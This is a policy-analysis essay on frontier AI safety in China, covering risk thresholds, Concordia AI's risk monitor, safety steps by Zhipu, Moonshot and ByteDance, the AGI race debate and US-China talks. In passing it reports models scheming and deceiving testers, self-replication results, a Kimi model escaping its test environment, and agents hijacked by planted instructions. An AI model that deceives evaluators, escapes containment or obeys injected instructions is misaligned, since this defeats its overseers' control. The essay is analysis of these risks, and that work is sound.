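One Chinese laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, has published thresholds. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released with Concordia AI in July 2025, sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The researchers place these lines by considering the setting in which people will use a model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

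A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory bases this approach on its "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line.

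The two organisations then tested about 20 Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas they examined.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models in the green zone |
| AI research without human control | All models in the green zone |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
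| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI systems | No red line crossed |

In a 2026 update, the laboratory's researchers added 17 complex hacking scenarios and began studying agents that expand their own memory and tools. They also found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.

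Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed of the 2025 tests, in issue 422 of his newsletter Import AI, that Chinese researchers were studying much the same dangers as Western ones and getting similar results, despite the countries' different political systems and cultures. Clark has no obvious reason to flatter China, since Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter export controls on the country. The self-replication tests also support his reading, because they have nothing to do with political content.

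However, researchers can arrive at similar tests by reading the same papers. AI Frontiers notes that the Shanghai evaluations build on global best practices, and a laboratory could adopt a standard list of dangers partly to earn respect abroad. The 2025 results are good evidence that skilled people in China know how to test for frontier risks and that a state-backed institution will fund the testing.

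Shanghai AI Lab's tests are much weaker evidence about how seriously Alibaba or Tencent takes frontier risk. The lab has government support, so it doesn't need to recover the cost of testing from customers. It tested other developers' models after they were released, when a bad result could no longer prevent the release. A commercial developer that adopted the same red lines would be promising to suspend its own product, a sacrifice the lab doesn't make when it tests other developers' models.

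### What the Frontier AI Risk Monitor measures

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives more direct evidence of what companies do because it tests their released models instead of relying on what they choose to disclose. At its launch in late 2025, it covered 15 developers from several countries and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

For each kind of risk, Concordia tests what a model can do and how safely it behaves. It combines the scores into a Risk Index, which goes up when a model becomes more capable and down when it becomes safer. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the index is a model's capability score multiplied by the share of safety tests it fails. A model that scores 60 on capability and fails 20% of the safety tests has an index of 12. If its successor scores 80 and still fails 20%, the index rises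 by a third, to 16. If the successor scores 80 and fails 50%, the index more than triples, to 40. A large jump is therefore more likely to come from worse safety than from greater capability.

In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reported that the cumulative maximum index had risen 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological risk over the previous year. Increases across the four areas ranged from 17% to 50%. The cumulative maximum is the highest score any model has reached so far, so it can never fall, and a single careless developer can raise it even while all the others improve.

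The results for individual model families are more useful for judging China. Two American families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, had low indices throughout. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen got riskier and then safer in the areas of misuse. xAI's Grok, also American, and Tencent's Hunyuan had the sharpest recent increases, Grok for loss of control and Hunyuan for biological risk.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Its Monitor covers foreign developers too, so the finding isn't about China alone. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests but have no equally dependable way to train it not to deceive its testers. Chinese companies already train models to refuse requests for political content, and can use similar methods for questions about weapons. A company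 that wants to show progress will tend to work on the problem it can solve.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the Monitor at the Shanghai conference on 19 July 2026, then announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is far larger than the previous year's 17–50%, but part of it may come from the new version, because harder tests or a different formula can change an index substantially. It would be much more alarming if Concordia scored old and new models in the same way. The threshold finding is less open to this objection if Concordia chose the threshold before seeing the results.

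### Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance in 2026

Three Chinese developers took new safety measures in the second half of 2026. Zhipu had already promised more than most, having signed both sets of commitments, and its head had signed the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines. On 14 August it launched GLM-5.3 but held back the downloadable weights. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation.

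Zhipu had a real danger to evaluate in GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can understand and exploit a real flaw, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. These scores come from *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Zhipu also worked with more than ten security teams, including some from Tsinghua and Tencent, to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers could fix them.

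The American security firm Recorded Future has linked one of those databases, CNNVD, to the Ministry of State Security, so a hawkish analyst could argue that Zhipu was supplying Chinese intelligence with unpatched flaws. But a responsible Chinese company would also ordinarily report flaws to a national database.

Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, as scheduled. It had announced that date before finishing the extra evaluation, which makes the delay weaker evidence of caution. Zhipu could still have cancelled the release, but it evidently expected the model to pass. Two weeks is a noticeable delay in a market where Zhipu had taken only two months to produce the new version, though customers who wanted GLM-5.3 in the meantime presumably had to use Zhipu's own service, which would have reduced the loss.

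The licence does little to limit misuse after release. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), users may modify the model and use it commercially. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review, and only if they want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The review requirement might therefore apply to a rival cloud company, but not to a criminal group.

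Moonshot gave up more when it deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. Zhipu had advertised its own model's hacking ability two months before. Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

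This is the best evidence from 2026 that a Chinese developer will make a sacrifice for safety. The sacrifice was small, though, since K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills and was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed American models, a Chinese developer slightly behind them could release stronger hacking models every few months while still meeting that aim.

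Regulation could also explain the decision. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have filtered its training data before the draft came out, so it wasn't reacting to the published text, but it may have known about the proposal in advance.

Filtering out hacking material limits the damage a model can do after it escapes a test environment, as Moonshot's own Kimi K3 did in August, but doesn't make the model less likely to try to escape. Zhipu's delay was also mainly about cyber risk, so both companies were addressing the kind of danger on which Concordia had already found progress.

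ByteDance's plans go further in addressing loss of control. In August, it reportedly created a department for AI data and safety on the same level as its Seed research unit and the video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). News of a second department, inside Seed, followed in October. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* describes an internal email that makes the department responsible for alignment training, risk monitoring, and preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The email also promises more cooperation with outside evaluators.

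This remit is clearly about frontier risk and has little to do with political content. An internal email is also better evidence than a press release because it is addressed to employees, though large companies know such emails leak. But the department is small so far. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was looking for 10 researchers.

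The Chinese news outlet The Paper, which obtained the email, called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up such a department. If so, the seventeen companies that had promised dedicated safety teams almost two years earlier either hadn't created them or had teams doing something narrower.

### The CNAS assessment and open weights

Two months before Zhipu's staged release, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security published *Red Lines*, a much harsher assessment of seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He argues that Americans should judge Chinese models by what they can already do rather than by how far they trail American ones, because a model that can carry out a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if a better American model exists.

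Remler is right about that, and Chinese scientists who worry about AI risk would probably agree. His best-known figure is that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This matches a 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which measured how easily an outsider could hijack an agent by planting hostile instructions in the material it was reading. The result is good evidence of weak security in one company's 2025 model, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a user who asked for a weapon, and it can't be generalized to all seven developers.

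Remler also writes that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and is an instrument of political control. As evidence he cites two items from the second version of TC260's Framework, on challenges to the social order and on supply chains. The Framework contains both, but he also has to explain its passages on weapons and on an AI that seeks power. His point that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services is stronger. Safety tests at Zhipu or Moonshot would not answer this concern, because Remler sees the greatest risks as coming from the political system. The later company measures should therefore change his view less than that of someone worried mainly about careless developers.

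Remler treats the release of powerful open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, as a form of proliferation that spreads dangerous abilities and makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Once the files are public, the developer can't monitor their users or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model, and a small amount of further training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Moonshot's filtering is a better safeguard here than refusals, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing material.

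Moonshot replies that open models help defenders, since more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. This is a fair argument for cyber risk, where defenders can repair a flaw as soon as a model finds it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software.

Chinese developers' habit of releasing the weights of powerful models is weak evidence of how worried they are about the risks, because they have other reasons to do it. Open weights win them users abroad, which is a strong commercial incentive, and they also have political encouragement. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, analyses openness as a strategy that Xi himself has set out. Concordia AI concluded in October that even the new export controls did not mean the end of open weights. Under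 these conditions, a moderately worried company would probably publish its weights, and so would an indifferent one. A company's decision to keep its best model closed because of a failed safety test, against its own interest and the leadership's preference, would be much stronger evidence of what it believes. Zhipu released its weights after two weeks, and Moonshot promised to publish those of K3.1 Pro by 4 November.

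## Whether China is racing to build superhuman AI

The sacrifices that Zhipu and Moonshot made in 2026 would mean little if their government were racing to build superhuman AI, because it would be unlikely to let them make larger ones. Many people in Washington think it is racing. Their argument has four premises:

1. China wants to dominate AI.
2. Its leaders think the way to do that is to build the most advanced models first. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence, which would outdo people at almost every mental task.
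3. China will therefore cut corners on safety to win.
4. So it is dangerous for other countries to hold back.

Williams (2025), then a fellow at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, makes the first and last claims directly in *Winning the Defining Contest*. He argues that Xi is preparing China to outpace the United States in AI, and he wants Americans to "run faster" and adopt AI widely without regulation based on exaggerated risks. The second claim influenced the Biden administration. Chan (2026) writes in *Does China care about AGI?* that key officials reasoned about AGI as they might have about the atomic bomb, believing that the balance of power would collapse if China reached it first. This belief became one of the main reasons for limiting China's access to advanced chips.

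Trump's officials also talk about a race. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026). OpenAI has described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The third premise also matters to McGuire, whose case for pressuring Beijing assumes that China won't restrain itself while it thinks it can catch up.

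### Leading in AI without racing to AGI

Critics mostly accept that China wants to lead in AI. In *Full Stack*, a report for the think tank RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) start from China's aim to become the global leader in AI by 2030, but they disagree with the hawks about what leading would involve. Chan (2025), in *China's AI industrial policy*, summarised their finding that Chinese policymakers aren't focused on winning a race to AGI, though some companies, including DeepSeek, are. Policymakers want an AI industry that can withstand American sanctions and raise productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

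Some of the hawks' evidence is also about technology in general. Williams quotes Xi urging scientists in June 2024 to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition", but he says the speech was about Chinese innovation as a whole. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects this phrase to leadership in AI and quantum technology, but Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* places it in a section on reducing dependence on foreign technology, such as chips, machine tools and basic software.

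Critics focus mostly on the second premise. Chan found very little about AGI in the main Chinese policy documents. AGI appears once, in passing, in the 2017 national AI plan. The recent "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, doesn't refer to it directly, and Xi didn't mention it at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI.

In 2023 the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), a term that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Chan thinks the leaders meant general-purpose AI. He cites a People's Daily article, published soon afterwards, that contrasted general AI with systems built for a single task.

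This article is weaker evidence than Chan suggests. In the passage he quotes, the writer also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it makes inferences "in a human-like way", which is close to what many Americans mean by AGI. But the writer's examples are modest, such as combining text with images and applying past experience to a new task, and the writer does not suggest a machine that improves itself or gives its owner military dominance.

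China's spending is better evidence of whether it is racing than its vocabulary. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on the question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic pointed out that the industry ministry had grouped AGI with the metaverse in a funding round, and that the projects involved data centres of 1,024 chips. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Believer's best example was the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robotics, new materials and much else. The backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government.

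Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of urgency. Chinese officials and executives are less sure than Americans that current methods will soon produce AGI. They tend to see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They also don't expect the first country to build AGI to keep all the benefits. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a meeting at Tsinghua University that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can rapidly copy it and sometimes improve on it.

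In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding gives the economic view a historical basis. He argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that led in inventing them. If he is right, a government that cares about power should care a great deal about adoption. But his theory is about what makes countries powerful, so it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so Beijing could make adoption its goal and still fail to achieve it.

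Some China specialists doubt that Beijing sees AI as a technology comparable to electricity. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that for Beijing AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, poses a different problem for Chan's view because it describes Wuhan's efforts to expose AI to real-world challenges as part of China's pursuit of general AI. If other cities are doing the same, putting AI in factories and city services could be a route to AGI as well as an alternative to it, and evidence of adoption would no longer count against the claim that China is racing to build AGI.

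The second premise does fit some companies. DeepSeek's founder has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 25-minute presentation on his company's path to AGI and then to a superintelligence that improves itself. Wu also runs a large cloud business that would benefit from the demand for computing this would create. Graylin spoke to Chinese developers in Shanghai in July 2026 and reported, in the collection with colleagues, that they generally meant something more practical by AGI, AI "smart enough to do human work", and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

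### Who benefits from the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) examines how the story of a race came about and how people use it. American companies have used it to argue against regulation, and officials have used it to justify building more power stations. At Brookings, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, similarly called the race in America a "rationalization of policy".

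Americans with an interest in saying that China is racing may still be right. Edelman rejects the slogan and knows how Washington uses it, but he thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he sees a political and economic imperative behind it. Testing the claim requires evidence from China, because evidence about American lobbying shows only why Americans repeat it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has also warned since 2018 that talk of a race could help to start one. There is some support for this in the chip industry, where officials who feared a Chinese race helped to create one. Chan (2026) told Congress, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that American export controls had pushed Beijing into a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make its own chips.

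The chip programme also shows that the Chinese state can mobilise when it considers a technology urgent. If it isn't mobilising for AGI, the most likely reason is that it doesn't want to. A hawk could reply that a government planning to build AGI in the 2030s, and expecting Washington to keep cutting off supplies, would start with this chip programme.

### Choice or a shortage of chips

China may also be holding back because it lacks the computing power to race toward superhuman AI. If so, the hawks would be right that China wants to race and wrong only in thinking that it currently can.

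The difference in resources is large. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He names both causes, including in *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March 2026, where he argues that Chinese developers are racing toward other goals. In his testimony, he lists these as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He doesn't say how much of this is by choice.

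Of the three axes, robots are the best evidence that China has chosen a different goal, because policymakers have chosen to fund them and to build on the country's strength in manufacturing. Efficiency is much weaker evidence. Chinese companies have worked hard on designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and on storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan says they did this "largely out of necessity". A company desperate to build AGI with too few chips would do the same, so its efficiency is almost no evidence of its goals. Cheap open-weight models are also weak evidence, since a company that can't offer the best model can still compete on price.

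ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that China's real shortage was of belief in AGI rather than of chips. China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small data centres, and many sat idle. This is reasonable evidence that nobody with the power to concentrate those chips thought AGI was close. It isn't conclusive, because less powerful chips are harder to combine, and Chinese practitioners told Graylin in 2026 that Huawei's were still about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

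The best way to tell choice from shortage is to see what China does when it can get more chips. When Washington became willing to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously let China buy, Beijing hesitated because it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chan argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would quickly have let companies import as many as possible. At least some of the shortage was therefore self-imposed, which is compatible with Beijing expecting a fifteen-year race but hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner will be decided in the next two or three years.

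Companies behaved differently from the government. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad. These developers are trying to get more computing power than they have at home. The shortage of computing power therefore explains the companies' behaviour fairly well, while the government's behaviour owes more to choice.

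### Signs of change in 2026

Most of the critics' evidence predates March 2026, when the new Five-Year Plan committed China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Chan had found an earlier reference in the 2017 plan, but it was about mathematical models and theories, so the new wording is broader.

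The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan is also very cautious. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI reviewed all 30 mentions of AI it found in the plan and concluded that "exploring" implied neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. According to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), the rest of the AI content mainly continues the AI+ programme, under which China aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". These assessments largely agree, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all interpret the same text.

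A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, argues that officials who gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages probably don't understand what it is. That's possible, but they might also understand it and think it is far off, or intend to pursue it quietly. Concealment seems the least likely explanation, because the government lets Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek talk about AGI constantly, and several state-backed institutes have AGI in their names.

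In February, Chan listed three changes that would suggest Beijing had begun to race: a rush to import chips, a state takeover of private data centres, and a shift from open to closed models. The third became more plausible in July, when Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. Graylin thinks the laboratories may not have been told, the government may have been divided, or the planned restriction may have been narrower than the reports implied.

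The narrow reading looks more plausible after October, when Concordia AI concluded that the new export controls didn't mean the end of open weights. Export restrictions are also ambiguous evidence of a race. China might impose them to protect a lead, but it might equally want to stop foreigners from using Chinese models for cyberattacks, or to gain bargaining power.

DeepSeek's ownership may matter more. Graylin reports that the company, the Chinese developer best known for wanting AGI, is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected long-term state support. State ownership makes Chan's distinction between a practical government and ambitious founders harder to maintain, although state-sector investors may simply want a famous national champion.

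On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that might follow once AI can improve itself. Matt Sheehan considered the article's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

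Chinese developers were discussing the same possibility more hopefully. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The post suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

In February, Chan could explain Beijing's calm partly by pointing out that official texts contained no prediction of a sudden AI takeoff. The *Qiushi* article weakens that explanation. The article is about danger, so it doesn't show that Beijing has started to race. But officials who come to believe in an intelligence explosion have a new reason to be careful and a new reason to want to get there first, and American officials who believed in one have often concluded that they should get there first.

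### Not racing and being careful

The critics have the stronger argument about the second premise. The Chinese government seems to have spent most of the past decade trying to spread AI through the economy, with little sign of a sprint to AGI, though this was becoming less certain by late 2026. That record could reflect caution about frontier AI risk, but it could also mean that Chinese officials didn't think AGI was coming soon.

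Officials who doubt that AGI is near have little reason to hurry towards it or to prepare for losing control of it. The state think tank CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for this reason. Chan shows that AGI is missing from Chinese policy, which refutes the hawkish claim that China is racing to build it and helps to explain why loss of control has had such low priority.

VandeHei takes the sceptical view that China isn't worried about job losses or rogue AI ending humanity, and mostly fears that AI will turn against the regime. He is wrong about jobs, since Concordia AI found that employment came up repeatedly in the Five-Year Plan, along with promises of monitoring and retraining. He is closer to the truth about rogue AI, at least in the plan, where the only specific risks Concordia found were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. TC260's latest Framework,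 published shortly before VandeHei's article, is much more specific about AI escaping control, but it is voluntary.

The third premise, that China will cut corners to win, is partly wrong about the government. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. A government that valued speed above everything wouldn't have imposed that delay, especially when it felt behind, although the delay had more to do with political control than with catastrophic risk. Singer and Sheehan also describe Beijing tightening control as it grows more confident in Chinese technology and loosening it as that confidence falls, which doesn't look like a single-minded race.

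However, companies can neglect safety even if states are not racing. They compete with each other for customers, and those short of computing power have less to spare for tests. Several people in the industry told Graylin that scarce chips would make laboratories more likely to cut corners. They had an interest in saying so, because they want Washington to relax its export controls, but the reasoning is sound. Chan, who rejects the race story, also told Congress that tests by the American government and others had found Chinese models worse at basic safety, such as resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Meanwhile, their developers were improving the models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own.

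Rapid adoption is risky too. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, worries that China's plan to put AI into six critical sectors could succeed so quickly that the government can't manage the disruption. His main example is graduate unemployment, which isn't a frontier risk. But adoption also affects frontier risk, because an agent that is hijacked or ignores its instructions can do far more damage if it has access to a factory or a hospital than if it only answers questions. Officials under pressure to meet adoption targets may resist safety checks just as firmly as officials trying to reach AGI first. The third premise can therefore be true even if the second is false. Williams's own argument follows this pattern, since he expects AI to become as ordinary as electricity and still wants Americans to adopt it faster with less regulation.

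The fourth premise depends even less on Chinese intentions. Most of the experts Axios spoke to said Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese ones carried on at their current pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after about six months, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race. In practice it would probably take longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by training on their outputs. But Chan thinks this explains only some of their progress.

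American restraint could therefore be unsafe even if Beijing isn't sprinting towards AGI, and it could be the right policy even if China might catch up. In early 2025, ChinaTalk listed Dario Amodei among those urging America to beat China to AGI. He now wants to slow frontier development and use tighter export controls to slow China too.

Evidence that China is cautious would have to come from how it handles the AI it is already rolling out. According to Singer, the AI+ plan calls for assessments of the risk to employment, so its planners do add checks when a danger concerns them. If they also required developers to test whether agents can be hijacked, or will resist being stopped, before deploying them in critical sectors, that would be much better evidence of caution than the lack of a race to AGI.

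## Whether Beijing negotiates on AI safety in good faith

On 14 May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. People who distrust Beijing and people who want more talks with it both cite this meeting, and they largely agree that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The two groups disagree about whether the Chinese approach was a sign of bad faith.

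A government negotiates in good faith if it wants the agreement under discussion and means to keep it. This is a stricter standard than taking the risk seriously, because a worried government might still sign an agreement it intended to break, for example if it expected the other side to cheat.

### The Geneva talks

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, backed a leading role for the United Nations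 and mentioned China's "stern stance" on American restrictions. Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no material outcome.

The official lists of participants show a less stark contrast between experts and diplomats. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, but the science ministry, the state planning commission, the industry ministry and the CAC also sent people. Four months later, the CAC's standards committee published the first version of its Framework, which discussed AI escaping human control, so at least one participating agency was working on the subject. The lists don't name the officials these agencies sent, who may have been junior or said nothing. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American side, held policy jobs themselves, although they may well have brought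 specialists.

The Americans had also ruled out negotiating over China's main concern. Before the meeting, an American official said that policies to protect US technology were "not up for negotiation" and that the Americans would raise the dangers of China's own use of AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) noted that American officials had told reporters they expected no concrete agreements. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, likewise described a meeting of mid-level officials for which both countries had set low expectations. So each side spent part of the day complaining about the other.

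The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) noted that the full details of the talks had not been disclosed. The claim that one side was much more technical than the other comes mainly from Americans, including McGuire, a former Biden official. It's probably true, since even Singer, who favours more dialogue, accepts it. But nobody has published a Chinese participant's account of why Beijing chose the people it did.

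### How much one delegation can show

There are at least two explanations for the makeup of the Chinese delegation. Beijing may have been insincere and come only to argue about chips, or it may have been concerned about extreme risks but organised differently. Diplomats would naturally lead a first official meeting with Washington, CnAISDA didn't exist yet, and most of the Chinese scientists who worried about catastrophe worked at universities. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the two sides expected different conversations.

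Suppose an observer starts by thinking the two explanations are equally likely. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last row describes something that might happen at a later meeting.

| What the observer learns | Chance if China is insincere | Chance if China is concerned but organised differently | Observer's new probability that China is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats lead the Chinese side and complain about chips | 90% | 60% | 60% |
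| The science, planning, industry and internet agencies also attend | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| At the next meeting, China again brings no technical experts | 90% | 30% | 77% |

The first piece of evidence raises the observer's confidence that China is insincere only from 50% to 60%, because almost any Chinese government would have objected to export controls. The presence of the other agencies then brings it most of the way back down. Someone who started at 80% would end up at about 82%, so the Geneva talks shouldn't have changed many minds.

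The result depends most on the 60% in the first row. A sceptic could put that figure at 20%, arguing that a government worried about AI catastrophe would nearly always send people who understood the technology. The first piece of evidence alone would then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 82%. Choosing between the two figures would require knowing whom China sends to first meetings on other technical subjects, such as nuclear safety or epidemics. Neither McGuire nor Singer makes that comparison.

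A second delegation of the same kind would be more informative, because by then Beijing would know what the Americans had complained about. After Geneva, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. No further talks took place for more than two years, but this is poor evidence about China, because the new Trump administration didn't want them either for much of that time. Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, as Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk in May 2026.

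### McGuire's argument

McGuire bases his view on more than Geneva. He accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and will have to cooperate in the long run, but he gives four reasons for thinking Beijing won't cooperate sincerely yet.

The first is that China fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears misuse. He put the gap at eight months in May 2026 and thought Beijing believed it could catch up. Sheehan offered some support for this on ChinaTalk, where he suggested, calling the idea "half-baked", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists with biological weapons because they think of terrorism as a domestic problem. Gewirtz disagreed, saying he could think of no regime that planned more for catastrophe than the Party under Xi. He attributed its lack of concern to assumptions about how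 much AI adds to what attackers can already do. If he is right, Chinese officials should become more worried as models improve, with or without American pressure.

There is some evidence of that in China's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability that the company at first withheld from the public. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, reports that official China initially treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for denying China access. Later it began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. This is largely a fear of American superiority, as McGuire would expect, but Lee thinks it gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules for misuse, cyberattacks and communication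 in a crisis.

McGuire's second reason is that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. Besides Geneva, he points to chip smuggling and to "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. Smuggling and distillation show that China wants the technology, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show that it wants talks in order to get it.

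The history of the Geneva talks also casts some doubt on this claim. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought" a dialogue on AI safety. Gewirtz recalls that the Biden administration pushed hard for one and Beijing was unreceptive, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. He says Beijing agreed after it realised that the world was looking to the two strongest countries for leadership and that talking had little downside. The two former officials may have different periods in mind. But if Beijing had seen the talks mainly as a route to chips, it should have been eager from the start. Gewirtz's account doesn't show that Beijing was worried about AI risk either, since he says it agreed partly because it had little to lose.

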